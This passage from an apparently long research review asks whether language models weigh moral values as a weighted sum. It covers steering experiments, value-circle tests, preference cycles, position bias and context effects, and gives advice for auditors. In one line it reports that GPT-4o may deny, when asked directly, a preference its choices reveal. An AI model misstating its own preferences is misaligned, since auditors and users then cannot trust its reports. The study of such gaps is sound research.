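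It is also unclear what steering with these directions does. The directions come from stories about violations, so adding the care direction makes an activation more like the one for a story about cruelty. Yet adding it raised the models' agreement with statements in favour of compassion. Perhaps the direction makes care more prominent as a subject, and the model then responds to that subject as it was trained to.

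### Why steering one direction at a time can't test a sum

An additive model would produce straight lines, but a model with an interaction can too. In the earlier formula, care × authority + fairness, authority changes how much care counts. In this example, all three values start at 1, and steering raises care or authority in steps of 1.

| Care | Authority | Fairness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
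| 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Raising care alone takes the total from 2 to 3 to 4, and so does raising authority alone. A researcher who saw only the first five rows would conclude that each adds one point per step, and would predict a total of 4 when both are at 2. The true total is 5. The interaction appears only when care and authority change together, so testing for it requires steering both at once.

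In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, each foundation also had its own rating. Steering care or authority changed the rating for that foundation. The experiment never combined the ratings into a single decision, so it could not show whether the steering effects add up.

### Why the slopes aren't weights

An auditor might still hope to use the slope of each line as a weight. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a steering push of the same size moved the care rating almost six times as far as the authority rating (0.239 points against 0.041), so the model appears to value care far more than authority.

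But the slopes depend on how the researchers built the direction. Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment on four models, using the ten sparse features for each foundation instead of the foundation's own direction. The models' values were the same as before, but the slope was larger in 17 of 20 cases, and authority and loyalty now had a clear effect in the Llama model.

A shallow slope could also mean either that a model gives authority little weight or that its judgments about authority are hard to shift. On a scale from 1 to 5, a model that already rates care at 4.8 has almost no room to go higher, so the value it rates highest could have one of the smallest slopes. Instruction tuning made the Qwen models two to four times harder to steer, while the Llama and Mistral models became easier to steer. It seems unlikely that tuning cut every moral weight in the Qwen models by more than half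 while raising the weights in the others.

Yu and colleagues came closer to a trade-off with a direction that runs from authority to care. They built it by subtracting the average activation for violations of authority from the average for violations of care. They then steered 14 models along this direction and gave them a questionnaire about Schwartz values. Steering towards care should raise universalism and benevolence and lower tradition and conformity. Across these four values and two broader groups of values, the change went in the expected direction in 64 of 84 cases. Answers to a question about political views moved towards the liberal end, as expected, in only 4 of the 14 models.

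The result suggests that the direction's effect isn't limited to the wording of one questionnaire, but it doesn't give an exchange rate because the models again rated each statement separately.

### Do steering directions form Schwartz's circle?

Schwartz's theory makes a more detailed prediction than Moral Foundations Theory. With twenty values spaced evenly around a circle, neighbours are 18 degrees apart, so their directions should have a cosine of 0.95. Values a quarter of the circle apart should have a cosine of 0, and opposites −1. Abootorabi and colleagues compared these predictions with the cosines between steering directions for all 190 pairs of values.

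The directions come from questions with two answers, one expressing a value and one neutral. Four of the seven methods compare a model's activations for the two kinds of answer. The simplest, contrastive activation addition (CAA), takes the difference between the two average activations. The other three search for a change that makes the model more likely to give the value-expressing answer. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and measured cosines in Qwen3.5-9B, before and after instruction tuning. The last two columns show how many percentage points more often the base models picked the value-expressing answer when steered.

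| Method | Built from | Match with circle, base | Match with circle, tuned | Gain, Qwen | Gain, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAS | Activations | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.0 | 19.9 |
| CAA | Activations | 0.46 | 0.24 | 11.7 | 17.6 |
| SphericalSteer | Activations | 0.40 | 0.20 | 9.4 | 17.6 |
| ODESteer | Activations | 0.27 | 0.21 | 9.7 | 6.6 |
| BiPO | Answers | 0.12 | −0.01 | 8.9 | 6.3 |
| OPT | Answers | 0.11 | 0.06 | 9.6 | 6.0 |
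| COLD-Steer | Answers | 0.03 | −0.06 | 5.5 | 7.5 |

OPT steered Qwen about as well as SAS did, with almost no trace of the circle. But on Llama-3.1-8B, three of the four activation methods had gains more than twice as large as those of any method built from answers.

Even the best match, a rank correlation of 0.51, accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the measured order. Part of the match may also come from the texts. The models' activations already had a correlation of 0.22 with the circle before anyone built a steering direction. Many of the texts express several values at once, and if the same text serves as an example of two neighbouring values, their directions will be similar whatever the model has learned. When Abootorabi and colleagues favoured texts with a single value, the correlations fell, but the difference between the two kinds of method remained, as it did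 when they paraphrased every question and answer.

The circle was clearer in larger models. With CAA, the correlation rose from 0.25 in the smallest Qwen3.5 model to 0.46 in the 9-billion-parameter one. Instruction tuning weakened the circle for all seven methods. Auditors mostly work with instruction-tuned models, so they should expect a weaker circle than the headline figure of 0.51 suggests.

The arrangement does seem to matter for side effects. Abootorabi and colleagues steered towards each value and measured the effect on the other nineteen. Steering towards a value tended to help compatible values more than opposed ones when the directions matched the circle better, but the side effects had little to do with the circle when the directions were built from answers. The researchers had first subtracted the average effect of steering towards each value and the average effect on each value,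 so opposed values may have gained less than usual rather than declined. Still, a direction's name and success rate don't show whether steering a model towards benevolence will also make it more conformist.

But the circle doesn't show how much weight a model gives each value. Power lies opposite universalism whichever of the two a person values more. In the same way, two models could have identical circles and make opposite choices whenever those values conflict. The steering test didn't measure these weights either, because the models chose between an answer that expressed a value and a neutral one, never between two values.

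### When moral value leaks into other judgments

A weighted sum needs a separate score for each attribute, but some models mix attributes up. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested whether models keep moral goodness separate from good grammar and from price. They took 17 sentences about actions that ranged from very immoral to very moral and wrote four versions of each, with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. In another set, they kept the grammar correct and added a background object, such as a watch on a nurse's wrist, at four price levels.

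People rated grammar and morality almost independently, with a correlation of 0.05 between the two. But Qwen2.5 7B rated the grammar of a perfectly grammatical sentence about abandoning one's children at −3.77 on a scale from −10 to 10, and that of a sentence about paying for clean water in poor villages at 9.29. The table shows how closely several models' ratings followed the quality they were supposed to measure, and how closely they followed people's moral ratings of the actions.

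| Model | Grammar rating: with grammar | Grammar rating: with morality | Price rating: with price | Price rating: with morality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.96 | 0.08 | 0.78 | 0.28 |

Moral value commonly affected judgments of grammar in open models but not in the closed ones. Its effect on judgments of price was more widespread. Grammar and price had little effect on the models' moral ratings, which agreed closely with people's.

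The evidence on price is weaker than the evidence on grammar because Cho and colleagues compared the models with retail prices, and nobody asked people to rate the economic value of the sentences. People rating a sentence that mentions a watch in the middle of a kidney donation might also be swayed by the donation, or might think it is part of what they should value.

The researchers found directions for moral, grammatical and economic value inside three open models and tried to suppress the moral one. In Qwen2.5 7B, this raised the correlation between price ratings and real prices from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. It also improved grammar ratings, while ratings of unrelated qualities, such as the size of animals, stayed the same. So the moral direction seems to contribute to errors in the price and grammar ratings, which a correlation between two probes could not have shown.

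How it contributes is less clear. Removing the moral part of the activation once had no reliable effect on the models' moral ratings, so Cho and colleagues subtracted it twice, which reverses it. If the leak only added some moral goodness to the price, removing the moral part once should be enough, and reversing it should make immoral scenes look more expensive. The relationship between the moral and economic directions also changed from layer to layer. In Qwen2.5 7B, sentences that scored high on the moral direction tended to score high on the economic one in an early layer (a correlation of 0.37) and low on it in a middle layer (−0.80). An auditor who looked at only one layer could therefore conclude that the two were positively related or that they were negatively related, depending on the layer.

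Leaks like this can distort a weight vector even if the model does combine values by adding them. Suppose a model gives care and economic value a weight of 0.4 each, but when asked to rate an option's economic value, it rates it half a point too high for every point of care. An auditor who uses the model's ratings as attribute scores will fit weights of 0.2 for care and 0.4 for economic value, because the inflated ratings already contain some of the care. The model will appear to weight economic value twice as much as care, when it weights them equally.

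Scoring economic value from real prices would fix that, unless the model also relies on the inflated value when it chooses. In that case, an auditor who uses real prices will fit weights of 0.6 for care and 0.4 for economic value. Those weights predict the model's choices correctly, but the model's internal weights are both 0.4, and the extra 0.2 for care comes from the model's mistake about what things are worth.

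## Do models choose as if they had stable weights?

Language models rank very different outcomes consistently, but are much less consistent when choosing between two moral wrongs of similar seriousness. Those close choices matter most to an auditor who wants to learn a model's weights, because in them a small difference in the weights changes the answer.

### Fitting a utility to every outcome

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs of outcomes and asked which they would prefer. The 500 outcomes included receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid strike that devastates the Earth. In most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they presented the options in both orders.

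They then looked for utilities that could explain the answers. In their formula, the utility of an outcome varies around an average μ with a variance of σ²:

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Φ converts the result into a probability, using the normal distribution. If a horse has an average utility of 1 and a kayak has 0.5, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model picks the horse 69% of the time. If each has a variance of 2, it picks the horse only 60% of the time. The logistic formula uses the same amount of noise for all choices, whereas this one lets the noise vary between outcomes.

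The researchers fitted the utilities to some of the choices and used them to predict the rest. The predictions were more accurate for models that scored higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. These models also had fewer circular preferences. Among the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples of outcomes were circular, compared with 25% for a model that answers by flipping a coin. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible results.

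These results are good evidence that capable models have something like an overall ranking of outcomes. Some pairs on the list are easy to compare, such as an asteroid strike and a kayak, because any sensible ranking would place them far apart. But the researchers focused their questions on outcomes with similar utilities, which made the test harder than random pairs would have.

The utilities predicted free-form answers less well. When the researchers asked open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire in a particular museum, the largest models named the option with the highest utility a little over 60% of the time.

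Mazeika and colleagues also translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, changed the wording and the labels, and put the questions after long software logs. For both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the utilities before and after these changes were highly correlated. Because this correlation covers the whole list of outcomes, it could stay high even if many outcomes with similar utilities swapped ranks.

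In the additive formula, a utility is the total V(x). The researchers estimated two numbers for each of the 500 outcomes, and none of them is a weight on care or fairness. These results, like the coherence of people's choices, support the stable ordering that a weighted sum requires, but they don't show that models compute such a sum.

### What is a life worth to GPT-4o?

Mazeika and colleagues came closer to estimating weights when they calculated exchange rates between goods. They fitted a curve to the utility of N units of each good:

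U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

On this curve, going from one life saved to ten adds as much utility as going from ten to a hundred. The researchers then calculated how much of one good has the same utility as a given amount of another. They report that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and note that it may deny having such a preference when asked directly.

A rate of ten to one could reflect a strong preference for Japanese lives, or it could mean that the model's utilities depend only weakly on the number of lives. Suppose one Japanese life has a utility 0.5 higher than one American life, and a is the same for both countries. Then one Japanese life has the same utility as e^(0.5/a) American lives. That is 1.6 lives if a is 1 and 12 if a is 0.2, although the 0.5 gap is the same in both cases.

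This is the same problem as dividing by a weight close to zero. The researchers left out goods whose curves fitted badly, but a nearly flat curve can fit very well. An auditor who publishes an exchange rate should also publish the slope *a*, so that readers can tell whether the rate reflects a large bias or a small bias in a model whose preferences barely depend on the number of lives.

### Does "always pick A" mean that the model doesn't mind?

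Models often favour an option because of where it appears. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever was labelled A. It took the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car in both orders when it was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models use "always pick A" to express indifference when they have to answer. They also found that averaging the two orders made the utilities predict choices much better, which they consider strong evidence for this explanation.

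Both results fit a simpler explanation, in which a model adds a small bonus to the score of whichever option comes first. The bonus would decide the choice only when the two scores are close, as they were for the car and $3,000. Averaging the two orders would cancel the bonus and so improve the predictions, whether or not the model is expressing anything.

The size of this bonus matters more to an auditor than its meaning, and the size seems to vary a lot between tests. In *Growth First, Care Second?*, Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave three models 5,728 dilemmas from four Reddit advice forums. When they reversed the order of the two options, about 92.5% of the choices stayed the same.

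The models' priorities were stable across the forums too. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o identify the value behind each option and sorted the values into four groups. All three models put exploration and growth ahead of benevolence and connection in dilemmas about careers, friendship and relationships. These are averages over many dilemmas, so they could hide many exceptions, but an auditor would expect averages like these from a model with stable weights.

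### Can a model rank moral wrongs?

Wasson and colleagues tested harder choices by pairing Clifford and colleagues' stories about moral violations and asking five models which violation was worse. They divided care into physical and emotional care, so the six moral foundations became seven principles. The stories came in six blocks, from most to least serious, each with 21 pairs. The models saw every block in two orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per model.

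The table shows how many of the 12 sets met each of three criteria. A set meets "one ranking" if the model agreed with a single ranking at least half the time on every pair, and "decisive" if it agreed at least nine times in ten. A set meets "mixture" if the probabilities could come from a model that switches between several rankings.

| Model | One ranking | Decisive ranking | Mixture of rankings |
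|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Total, out of 60 | 36 | 8 | 13 |

Mixtures fit less often than single rankings because a mixture puts strict limits on the probabilities. If a model always judges A worse than B and B worse than C, every ranking in the mixture must rank A as worse than C, so the model must also judge A worse than C every time. A model that judged A worse than C only half the time would still pass the test for a single ranking.

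The test for mixtures also requires an almost exact fit. Chawla, Thompson and Young instead asked which description best predicted a model's choices, which may be why their result was more favourable.

These results look much worse than those of Mazeika and colleagues mostly because the test is stricter. Seven principles form 35 triples, and a set fails if even one of them is circular. Wasson and colleagues list 39 circular triples out of 2,100, or just under 2%. If circular triples occurred at random, that rate would make about half of all sets fail. Of the 24 sets that failed, 15 had only one circular triple. For GPT-5.2 the rate was about 0.5%, similar to what Mazeika and colleagues found for the largest models.

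The models also did far better than chance. Only 0.24% of the roughly 2.1 million ways to answer 21 two-option questions contain no cycles.

### Rankings that flip

The order of the options is a more serious problem. When Wasson and colleagues reversed the order, the ranking or the list of circular triples changed in 26 of 30 comparisons. Three of the four stable results came from GPT-5.2 and the other came from DeepSeek.

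Some of these changes were very large. With the most serious stories in the original order, Grok ranked violations of liberty worst and violations of loyalty least bad. In the reversed order, the two swapped places, and 20 of the 21 comparisons changed direction. The ranking from the reversed order was one of the eight decisive ones in the experiment.

A model can pass a test of transitivity by choosing on position alone. If a questionnaire always lists A before B, B before C and A before C, a model that always picks the first option will choose A over B, B over C and A over C, which is perfectly transitive. Swapping the options in each pair will produce the opposite ranking. Grok's answers came close to this pattern. An auditor who tested only one order could therefore mistake a strong position bias for firm values.

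Random variation can't explain these reversals. Wasson and colleagues read the probabilities that a model gave to "1" and "2" as the first token of its reply, instead of counting answers. An identical prompt gives identical probabilities each time, so the change in order caused any change in probability.

This method captures only snap judgments, and models sometimes reach a different conclusion when they can explain themselves first. The researchers also had to leave out models whose probabilities aren't available, such as Claude. It remains unclear whether reasoning would make the rankings more stable.

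### What averaging hides

Wasson and colleagues also averaged each model's probabilities over all 12 sets. For four of the five models, the averages fitted both a single ranking and a mixture of rankings. All four models ranked physical care first and loyalty last, with the other principles in nearly the same order. Gemini was one of the four, even though none of its individual sets fitted a mixture.

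Averages of this kind can create order. If every set fits a mixture of rankings, the average has to fit one as well, but the average can also fit when none of the sets does. For single rankings, averaging can create order or destroy it. Wasson and colleagues give this example:

| | A over B | B over C | A over C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 | A, B, C |
| Second set | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.00 | B, C, A |
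| Average | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.45 | A cycle |

Wasson and colleagues report that the averaged rankings of GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok match none of the rankings from those models' individual sets. This is true of DeepSeek and Grok, and also of Gemini, but the paper's own results contradict it for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2's averaged ranking is physical care, sanctity, liberty, fairness, emotional care, authority, loyalty, and the model gave exactly that ranking in both orders of the fourth block. The average also approximately describes its rankings in several other blocks.

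The averaged ranking may also reflect the stories more than the principles. People had rated how wrong the behaviour in each story was. Here are the averages of their ratings over the six blocks, next to the averaged ranking that GPT-5.2 and Gemini shared:

| Principle | People's average rating | Place in people's ratings | Place for GPT-5.2 and Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical care | 3.15 | 1 | 1 |
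| Sanctity | 3.13 | 2 | 2 |
| Emotional care | 3.00 | 3 | 5 |
| Fairness | 2.97 | 4 | 4 |
| Liberty | 2.65 | 5 | 3 |
| Authority | 2.50 | 6 | 6 |
| Loyalty | 2.10 | 7 | 7 |

The two lists are the same except that emotional care and liberty are swapped. A model with no general view about loyalty would produce almost this ranking if it judged each story about as harshly as people do. The loyalty stories include a coach's wife who sponsors a bake sale for a rival team, while the stories about physical care include a boy who sets traps to kill stray cats. Like any weight, the ranking depends on the range of cases. The ratings can't show whether the loyalty stories are milder or people care less about loyalty, because either would lower the scores.

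### How much does context change a model's choices?

In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) changed how moral dilemmas were described while keeping the moral rule and the available actions the same. In one dilemma, a gang is holding hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. They rewrote dilemmas like this in up to three ways. One version spelled out the good consequences of breaking the rule, another described the victims' suffering vividly, and the third replaced strangers with people close to the chooser, such as family.

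The researchers tested 22 models on 302 dilemmas and rewritten versions of them. Most models usually followed the rule in the original version, but nearly all became more likely to break it in the rewritten versions, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. On average, spelling out the consequences had the largest effect and changing the relationship had the smallest.

These shifts are unlikely to come from the order of the actions or the wording of the question. For each version of a dilemma, the researchers averaged 60 answers across three forms of the question and both orders of the actions. They turned off reasoning in the main experiment, but turning it on made only a marginal difference.

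People are also sensitive to context, but in a different way. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, changing the relationship had the largest effect (12 points) and spelling out the consequences had the smallest (8 points). Models that agreed with people about the original dilemmas didn't necessarily respond to the changes as people did. An auditor who compared a model with people only on the original versions would miss any such difference.

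Sauter and Schirmer also tried to control the effect of context by steering one model, Llama-3.1-8B. They subtracted its activations for the original dilemmas from those for the rewritten ones, giving more weight to dilemmas where rewriting had made the model more likely to break the rule. Adding the resulting direction increased the effect, and subtracting it reduced the effect. Scores on general tests fell by 1 to 3 points.

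Strong negative steering made the model less likely to break the rule than it had been in the original dilemma, so it did more than cancel the effect of context. The steering direction may therefore partly represent rule-breaking in general. This would make sense, because the researchers built it mainly from cases where the model had moved towards breaking the rule.

### An added term or a different weight?

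Sauter and Schirmer plotted each model's average probability of breaking the rule in the rewritten dilemmas against its average in the originals. For all three kinds of context, the line through the 22 models had a slope close to 1. This means that models that usually followed the rules shifted by about as much as models that often broke them.

An additive model could produce this result. If "a family member is in danger" is an attribute with a positive weight, it adds the same amount to the case for breaking the rule whenever it is present, without changing the other weights. In the logistic formula, an added term has the largest effect on probabilities near 50%, so the slope needn't be exactly 1. If the term raises an average from 20% to 29%, it raises one of 40% to 52%, which gives a slope of about 1.2. With only 22 models, that slope may be hard to distinguish from 1.

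But parallel lines between models don't show that context works as an added term within any of them. For example, two models might each decide whether to commit a crime to help someone. For the first, having a family member in danger adds 1 to the case for the crime. For the second, it lowers the weight on obeying the law from 1 to 0.5. The table shows how much each change raises the log-odds of committing the crime.

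| Crime | Seriousness | Added term | Halved weight on the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| Serious | 3 | +1 | +1.5 |
| Average | 2 | +1 | +1 |

The average shift is the same, so averages can't distinguish the two models. The auditor has to tell the same story with crimes of different seriousness, and tell each version once about a stranger and once about a relative. If the relationship has a larger effect when the crime is more serious, it changes the weight on the law. In the second model, the relationship and the seriousness of the crime interact, so no fixed weights on those two attributes can reproduce its choices.

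The auditor should also combine different kinds of context. Suppose a model smuggles medicine for a stranger 20% of the time. This rises to 40% if the patient is its user's child, and to 30% if the story vividly describes a stranger's suffering. Adding the two changes in log-odds predicts 53% when the patient is the user's child and the suffering is described vividly. If the model instead smuggles the medicine 80% of the time, the relationship and the vivid description reinforce each other.

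Sauter and Schirmer note that they can't study such interactions because they changed only one thing at a time. The 108 dilemmas for which they wrote all three variations would be a good starting point, but 60 answers per version are too few to find an interaction in a single dilemma. With the probabilities above, the margin of error for the difference between the observed and predicted percentages is over 20 points. An auditor would need roughly 1,700 answers per version to reduce it to about 5 points, or could use the first-token probabilities, which have no sampling error.

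### When one attribute decides

In some tests, a model's choices seem to depend on a single attribute. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked models which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, drank once a month or five times a day, and either had skin cancer in remission or was healthy apart from their kidneys. This gives eight kinds of patient and 28 possible pairs.

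Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, whatever the patients' health and drinking habits. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B always chose the lighter drinker. The 289 people who answered the same questions usually put age first, but could prefer an older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had had cancer. Dickerson and colleagues compare the models' behaviour to a lexicographic ordering, which works like the checklist model described earlier, and contrast it with people's more flexible judgments.

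However, a weighted sum can reproduce both patterns, because each attribute has only two levels. In this table, a patient scores points for being young, drinking little and being healthy.

| Patient | Weights of 4, 2 and 1 | Weights of 4, 3 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Young, heavy drinker, has had cancer | 4 | 4 |
| Old, light drinker, has had cancer | 2 | 3 |
| Old, light drinker, healthy | 3 | 5 |

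If youth has a weight of 4 and the other two attributes have weights of 2 and 1, the young patient always wins, as with DeepSeek. If the weights are instead 4, 3 and 2, the young patient beats an older one who is better on only one of the other attributes but loses to one who is better on both, much as in people's choices. The difference between DeepSeek and people could therefore come from different weights rather than from people combining attributes more flexibly.

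To test whether age has absolute priority, an auditor would need to use pairs of patients who are closer in age. A model with a large but finite weight on age should prefer a healthy 31-year-old who hardly drinks to a 30-year-old heavy drinker who has had cancer, while a model that gives age absolute priority would choose the 30-year-old.

Another experiment in the study is better evidence that models don't simply care about fewer things than people do. The patients in it differed in age, drinking and number of dependents. GPT-4o and the DeepSeek models preferred a patient with more dependents when the patients were otherwise identical, but not always when age or drinking also differed. This fits a small positive weight on dependents. Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred patients with fewer dependents, so its weight would be negative.

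The models were also more decisive than people. Across the questions, 17% of people's answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6% of each model's. The models rarely chose to flip a coin when given that option, and they usually still picked a patient when they could instead say that both deserved the kidney or that they needed more information. *Mind the Gap*, by contrast, found that many models nearly always choose a neutral answer when a concrete scenario allows one. Whether forcing a choice creates a preference that a model wouldn't otherwise express seems to depend on the model and the question.

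Part of this consistency may come from the procedure. As in the studies of people, Dickerson and colleagues kept earlier questions and answers in the conversation, so a model could see its earlier decisions. To test whether a model has stable priorities, an auditor should also ask each question in a new conversation.

### Dilemmas that get worse

A model's earlier choices can also be part of the context. *The Staircase of Ethics* (Wu, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) presents 3,302 five-step dilemmas. In one, someone who badly needs money finds a wallet. A stranger who doesn't seem to recognize the wallet then claims it, and later pulls a knife. At each step, the model saw the story so far and its own earlier choices, then chose between two actions.

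As the dilemmas escalated, the nine models' priorities mostly stayed in the same order, which for most of them was care, fairness, sanctity, authority, liberty and loyalty. The strength of their preferences changed more. Llama 3 70B chose authority over liberty 62% of the time at the first step and 33% at the last, and DeepSeek-V3's rate of choosing authority over fairness fell from 47% to 26%.

These models may give authority less weight under pressure, but the acts also change between steps of a dilemma. The last step might involve torture where the first involved a small lie, so the models may choose against authority because the order is worse, not because authority's weight has fallen. To separate these explanations, an auditor would have to use the same pair of actions at the beginning and end of a story.

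Wu and colleagues compared dilemmas with and without the earlier steps of the story. Without those steps, the models focused more on care and their choices were less coherent across the story. This suggests that the history matters, although removing it also removes facts that may be relevant to the choice.

The researchers also mistakenly describe the models' preferences as non-transitive. In DeepSeek-V3's choices, care beat sanctity 59% of the time, sanctity beat fairness 57%, and care beat fairness 52%. These results don't form a cycle, which would require fairness to beat care.

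The numbers do conflict with a simpler model in which each foundation has one fixed score. Under that model, the logistic formula predicts that care beats fairness about 66% of the time, well above the observed 52%. But the dilemmas between care and fairness are different from those between care and sanctity. If less harm was at stake in the care-fairness dilemmas, a model with fixed weights on care and fairness could produce all three percentages.

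### One option or six?

In *From Stability to Inconsistency*, Jotautaitė, Phuong and colleagues (2025) varied the number of options they gave models. They wrote 1,079 dilemmas, each with six possible actions, one for each moral foundation. They asked models whether they would take a single action, and also asked them to choose from two, three or all six.

Models from four companies chose care and fairness most often and rarely chose loyalty or sanctity. But GPT-4o, which seldom chose the sanctity action from a list, agreed with it fairly often when it was the only option. Llama 3 70B often chose the authority action from a list but rejected it when it was presented alone.

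GPT-4o's behaviour is compatible with stable weights, because an action can score high enough to be acceptable and still lose to a better one. Llama's result is harder to reconcile with stable weights. If authority wins against five alternatives and still isn't acceptable, the alternatives shouldn't be acceptable either. A model that rejects the authority action on its own, accepts the care action on its own, and then picks authority over care is not using one score for each action. Jotautaitė and colleagues report averages over many dilemmas, which don't show how often this happened within a single dilemma.

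### Weights that depend on the language

If a dilemma means the same thing in two languages, a model with fixed weights should resolve it the same way in both. Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, tested 13 open models in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. They used a dictionary of moral words to score how strongly each scenario evoked the moral foundations, and estimated how these scores affected whether the models judged an action permissible.

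The effects varied between languages and sometimes changed sign. Words associated with authority made models less likely to judge an action permissible in English, Russian and Chinese, but more likely in Arabic and Spanish. Words associated with care made that judgment more likely in four of the six languages in translated scenarios. In a separate set of dilemmas written by people in each language, the researchers found no significant effect of care in any of the six.

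This doesn't show that the models' weights changed sign. The researchers also translated the dictionary, so it may detect authority better in some languages than in others. A word about authority can also describe an action that supports it or one that defies it. And the models matched people's answers much less closely in Hindi than in English, which suggests they sometimes misunderstood the question. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* compared rankings of moral priorities instead of words and found that the rankings were largely the same across languages.

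### Which way of failing is it?

The evidence for the four ways in which a weight vector can fail is uneven.

| Way of failing | Clearest evidence in models' choices | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing attribute | Reversing the options changed the result in 26 of 30 comparisons | Very little, because only the order changed |
| Weight changes with context | Authority lost more often to liberty and fairness as dilemmas escalated | The later steps involve different acts |
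| Attributes don't form a sum | No clear case | The experiments changed one thing at a time or used only two levels |
| No stable ordering | 24 of 60 sets of moral choices contained a cycle | Near-ties, since most of these sets had only one circular triple |

These experiments were very unlikely to find an interaction between moral considerations, so the lack of a clear case in the third row is not evidence that models add those considerations up. A test like the dilemma about the jaywalking girl could find one.

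To separate noise from a meaningful dependence on context, an auditor can ask whether a change in the model's answers would recur, and whether the difference in context gives the model a reason to choose differently. If a model gives different answers to an identical prompt, the variation is random noise, and more answers will average it out. A preference for the first option recurs, so collecting more answers in the same order won't remove it. But the order gives no moral reason to choose either option, so the auditor can reverse it and average the results, or add a term for position to the formula.

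A change in the relationship between the people in a dilemma can matter morally. Many people think parents may do things for their own child that they may not do for a stranger, though few would accept the same partiality from a judge. The vivid descriptions are harder to classify. They were supposed to leave the facts alone, so on a strict view they should not affect the choice, but they might also draw attention to suffering that a model had not accounted for.

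An auditor should look at the results for each context before averaging them. If a model breaks the law for relatives 70% of the time and for strangers 10% of the time, an average of 40% describes neither case. The average also depends on how many of the test cases involve relatives.

Averaging over the order of the options gives a fairer estimate of the model's priorities, but users ask each question in only one order. For Grok and the most serious stories, the averaged probabilities would be fairly close to 50% on most pairs, while its actual answers would lean according to which story came first. A vector that left out position would therefore predict those answers poorly, even if the auditor had estimated the moral weights carefully.

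## How could a weight vector be tested, and what could be reported in its place?

An auditor can test a weight vector by changing several attributes at once and looking for choices that it predicts wrongly.

### A test that a weighted sum can fail

Before collecting any answers, the auditor writes down the attributes, the range of each one, and how large an error would count as a failure. This removes the temptation to add an attribute for every answer that doesn't fit.

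The next step is a full factorial design, which includes every combination of levels. Five attributes with two levels each make 32 combinations, and five with three levels each make 243. Every combination needs several stories, because a model may react to a detail peculiar to one story. If some combinations are impossible, the auditor has to leave them out or choose different attributes.

The auditor then asks each question in a new conversation, once with each option listed first. If the model's first-token probabilities are available, as they were for Wasson and colleagues, the auditor can look at each story and order separately before averaging.

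After that, the auditor fits the weighted sum to some of the stories, with an extra term for position. If an attribute has more than two levels, the auditor should let its effect be nonlinear, as in the models that Cousins and colleagues fitted to people's kidney decisions. Otherwise, a simple threshold in one attribute would look like evidence that the attributes don't combine by addition.

The last step is to use the sum to predict the model's choices in the remaining stories and compare those predictions with the ones from a more flexible model trained on the same data.

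### Two attributes that matter and average to zero

Suppose a company asks a language model which of two employees deserves a commendation. One employee's description never changes. The other, Maya, either stood by her team or broke ranks, and the team was either doing honest work or hiding a safety fault. The auditor gets these results:

| Maya | Her team | Model picks Maya | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
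| Broke ranks | Honest | 50% | 0 |
| Stood by the team | Honest | 73% | 1 |
| Broke ranks | Hiding a fault | 73% | 1 |
| Stood by the team | Hiding a fault | 50% | 0 |

The model favors Maya when she stands by an honest team or blows the whistle on a dishonest one. Standing by the team raises her chances by 23 percentage points when the team is honest and lowers them by 23 when it isn't, so loyalty's average effect (its AMCE) is zero. The average effect of the hidden fault is zero for the same reason. An auditor who published only the averages would report that the model ignores both loyalty and what the team was doing.

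The interaction is the log-odds with both attributes, minus the log-odds with each one alone, plus the log-odds with neither: 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2. An auditor who had seen only the first three rows would have given each attribute a weight of 1 and added the weights to predict log-odds of 2, or 88%, for the last row, where the true figure is 50%.

The weight on loyalty therefore depends on which cases the auditor includes. It is 1 when calculated from the first three rows and 0 when calculated from all four. If nine in ten teams are honest, standing by the team raises Maya's chances by about 18 points on average, and loyalty looks like one of the model's firmer values.

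An interaction this large is easy to detect. With 60 answers per row, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −3.1 to −0.9. The auditor would need at least 300 answers per row to distinguish an interaction of −0.5 from zero.

### How much could any formula predict?

No formula can reliably predict random choices, so the auditor needs to know which of the weighted sum's errors a more flexible model could have avoided. Agrawal and colleagues used a neural network as the flexible model to estimate this for people's choices. In the commendation example, a table of the four percentages can serve as the flexible model.

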